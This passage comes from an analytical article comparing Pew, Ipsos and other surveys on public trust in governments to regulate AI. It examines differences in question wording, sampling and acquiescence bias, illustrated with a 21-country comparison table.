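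Attitudes to AI probably still have some influence. Within most countries, people excited about AI had more trust than people concerned about it, and general political trust might not explain all of that difference. An analyst could help settle this by using Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Survey Data*, which is available to anyone who registers for an account, to compare people in the same country who support the same party and are equally satisfied with democracy. If the excited were still more trusting than the concerned, the answers about trust would reflect views of AI as well as of the government. If the gap disappeared, there would be little reason to treat own-country trust as an opinion about AI.

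## Other surveys that ask about the same trust

*The Ipsos AI Monitor 2025* provides another check on Pew's figures, using a different question and different respondents. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos (2025), a market research company based in Paris, asked people in 30 countries how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", with their own country's name filled in. On average 54% agreed, with national figures ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

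Ipsos's 54% is close to Pew's 55% mostly by coincidence. Ipsos's figure is an average, while Pew's is a median. Ipsos also surveyed nine countries that Pew did not, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Chile, and trust across those nine averaged 63%. In the 21 countries that both surveys covered, trust averaged 49% in Ipsos's survey and 56% in Pew's.

### Differences in wording and samples

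Ipsos asked about trust in the government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew asked about trust in the country to regulate it "effectively". These differ because a government can mean well and still regulate badly. Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence, which is more common in some countries than in others.

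Ipsos also surveyed a different group of people, describing its 23,216 respondents as online adults under 75. This leaves out few people apart from the oldest in Sweden or Canada, but a large part of the population in countries where many people have no internet access. Respondents there are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI from a Stanford University institute, includes a similar warning about another online survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The Nigerians in that survey were disproportionately urban and highly educated.

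Answers about AI itself suggest that Ipsos and Pew reached different groups of people in the less connected countries. In Indonesia, 91% of Ipsos's respondents agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only a little over half of Pew's had heard of it. In India, 67% of Ipsos's respondents agreed that they had a good understanding, while 46% of Pew's had heard of AI. People exaggerate what they know, but probably not enough to explain these gaps.

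### The 21 countries in both surveys

The table compares Ipsos's results with those Poushter and colleagues published. It lists the countries in order, from those where Ipsos found much less trust than Pew to those where it found much more. The figures are percentages of respondents, and the differences are in percentage points.

| Country | Trust country (Pew) | Trust government (Ipsos) | Difference | Do not trust government (Ipsos) |
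|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64 | 40 | −24 | 48 |
| India | 89 | 65 | −24 | 25 |
| Hungary | 56 | 33 | −23 | 59 |
| Germany | 70 | 49 | −21 | 42 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 48 | −20 | 44 |
| Australia | 65 | 46 | −19 | 46 |
| UK (Great Britain in Ipsos) | 57 | 39 | −18 | 48 |
| United States | 44 | 31 | −13 | 58 |
| Turkey | 60 | 48 | −12 | 43 |
| Japan | 41 | 32 | −9 | 51 |
| South Africa | 64 | 55 | −9 | 38 |
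| South Korea | 55 | 46 | −9 | 47 |
| Sweden | 55 | 46 | −9 | 45 |
| France | 47 | 42 | −5 | 49 |
| Spain | 55 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 76 | +2 | 18 |
| Poland | 53 | 61 | +8 | 28 |
| Brazil | 36 | 48 | +12 | 40 |
| Italy | 37 | 50 | +13 | 41 |
| Mexico | 50 | 67 | +17 | 26 |
| Argentina | 33 | 61 | +28 | 29 |

A few countries rank similarly in both surveys. India and Indonesia are in the top three of both, and the United States, Japan and France are in the bottom six of both. Spain and South Africa are in the upper or middle part of both lists.

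The two rankings otherwise have little in common. Of the 21 countries, Argentina is last in Pew's survey and joint fourth in Ipsos's. Mexico is fifteenth in Pew's and second in Ipsos's, while Canada is joint sixth in Pew's and seventeenth in Ipsos's. The correlation between the two sets of figures is 0.32, which could be due to chance with so few countries. Without India and Indonesia, it is about zero.

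So a country's exact rank in Pew's list depends heavily on how the question is asked and who answers it.

The word "government" probably explains some of the drop, and Hungary is the best example. Among Ipsos's Hungarian respondents, 55% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 55% trusted other people not to discriminate. Both figures are above the 30-country averages, but only 33% trusted the government to regulate AI. These respondents were not generally distrustful, and they may have been thinking of Viktor Orbán's government, whereas Pew's respondents were rating "Hungary".

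The word "government" does not always lower trust, since trust was higher in Argentina, Mexico, Italy and Brazil in the survey that used it. Perhaps some Argentines had a higher opinion of President Javier Milei's government than of the Argentine state, but neither survey included a question about this.

Argentina's difference also remains when people who were unsure are left out. In Pew's survey 23% of Argentines were not sure, while in Ipsos's about 10% neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who gave an opinion, trust was 43% in Pew's survey and 68% in Ipsos's, a gap of 25 points.

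Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is another possible explanation for the high figures in Latin America. It would also explain why trust in the government and trust in companies to protect personal data have a correlation of 0.80 across the 30 countries in Ipsos's results. But people who agree with everything should also agree that AI products make them nervous, and the correlation between nervousness and trust in the government is only 0.04. This doesn't rule out acquiescence, because nervous people may also be less trusting, which would lower the correlation.

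Excitement about AI is more closely related to the answers. The share of people who say AI products make them excited has a correlation of 0.71 with the share who trust their government to regulate AI. (All these correlations are calculated from the published percentages.) Ipsos's question may therefore pick up more enthusiasm for AI than Pew's does, or excitement and trust may both come from a general optimism about where the country is heading. Low trust doesn't explain nervousness in general, although Ipsos suggests it could explain some of it in the United States. Japanese trust was about as low as American trust, yet only 29% of Japanese respondents were nervous, the lowest share in the survey. Indians were among the most nervous and among the more trusting, at 65% on both.

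The comparison also gives little sign that people interviewed at home were too polite to criticise their country. Such politeness should make Pew's figures exceed Ipsos's mainly in the seven shared countries where Pew interviewed face to face. But Ipsos's figures were on average two points higher than Pew's in those countries, and 11 points lower in the 14 where Pew used the phone or the internet. Differences between the samples could be masking an effect of politeness. Still, Ipsos's figure for India was 24 points lower than Pew's, and the gap was at least as large in Canada, where Pew interviewed by phone.

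India's 65% in this survey is the best available check on its 89% in Pew's. It supports the finding that Indians are more trusting than most, but not that they are far ahead of everyone else. Seven of the 30 countries, including Mexico and Chile, had higher figures than India.

### Why the United States is last in only one survey

The United States had the lowest trust of any country in Ipsos's survey, but in Pew's it ranked above Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece. Ipsos didn't survey Greece. The order of the United States and Japan means little, because they were within three points of each other in both surveys. Hungary was within two points of the United States in Ipsos's survey, which averaged about 770 respondents per country. Even perfectly random samples of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the United States, Japan or Hungary could be last.

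Trust in the remaining three countries, Italy, Brazil and Argentina, was 12 to 28 points higher in Ipsos's survey than in Pew's, while American trust was 13 points lower. Either difference alone would have put the United States below all three.

Wording may explain the lower American figure, because Pew also recorded very little confidence when it asked Americans about "the U.S. government" in 2026. Timing can't explain it, because Pew questioned Americans from 24 to 30 March 2025, while Ipsos was also conducting its survey.

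The samples may have contributed to the difference, since Pew's randomly recruited panel includes the older and offline Americans whom Ipsos left out. Ipsos's age limit alone can't matter much, because only about a tenth of American adults are above it. Even if they were 20 points more trusting than everyone else, leaving them out would lower the national figure by only about two points.

The higher figures for Brazil and Argentina could come partly from the switch from home interviews to an online sample. Italy's figure is harder to explain, because most Italians are online and one might have expected naming the government to lower trust there, as it apparently did in Hungary.

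Americans' trust in their government on AI is low by either measure, but it isn't safe to say that it is the lowest of any country. Of the 21 countries in both surveys, only the United States had more distrust than trust in each, though in Pew's the gap was too small to rule out a tie.

### How the AI Index uses the two surveys

Many readers will know Ipsos's figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which lists the American 31% among the highlights of its chapter on public opinion. The 31%, 54% and 81% in that chapter are Ipsos's 2025 results, so they do not independently confirm Ipsos's findings. The AI Index also includes some unpublished Ipsos data from China, but China is not in its chart of trust in government.

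The next page of the AI Index gives Pew's result that 44% of Americans expressed trust and 47% distrust. It describes this as trust in "the government's ability to regulate AI effectively", although Pew asked about the United States. A reader could easily mistake 31% and 44% for conflicting measurements of the same thing. The chapter also states that China was consistently rated lowest of the outside powers in Pew's survey. That is wrong for several countries, including Indonesia, where China was more trusted than either the United States or the EU.

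The same chapter also includes the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey covering all 50 states. In 2025 the project asked Americans whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Of respondents nationwide, 41% expected it not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure. In every state, more people worried about too little regulation than too much.

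Neither Pew's trust question nor Ipsos's separates these two complaints. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about federal regulation, even though they were far apart on trust in Pew's 2025 survey. Americans in both parties may want stricter rules but disagree about whether the people in power will write good ones.

### Pew's 2026 survey

Ipsos first asked its question about government in 2025, so those results show no trend. Pew's 2026 survey is a better place to look for one. It covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, and Lippert, Laura Silver, Richard Wike and Moira Fagan published the results on 17 September.

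Pew did not ask about regulation in all 37 places. According to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the result covers 12 countries and regions. Seven of them are the middle-income places where The News International reported a median of 43% for trust in China, so the other five are presumably high-income. China led in places including the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Pew's 2025 survey on AI had not covered.

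CGTN's headline makes China's lead sound more general than it is. The 12 places are a third of those in the survey, and the 43% figure covers only the middle-income ones.

Pew seems to have repeated the question about people's own country. The summary of Pew Research Center's chapter on regulation, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, reports that "many people trust their own country more than any other regulator". The summary doesn't name the countries or give percentages, so it is not yet possible to tell whether own-country trust has risen or fallen since 2025.

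The finding fits the 2025 pattern. But as with trust in China, a new median could differ from the old one just because Pew surveyed different countries. For example, it could be well above 55% if most of the countries surveyed were like Malaysia, where Ipsos found that 73% trusted the government.
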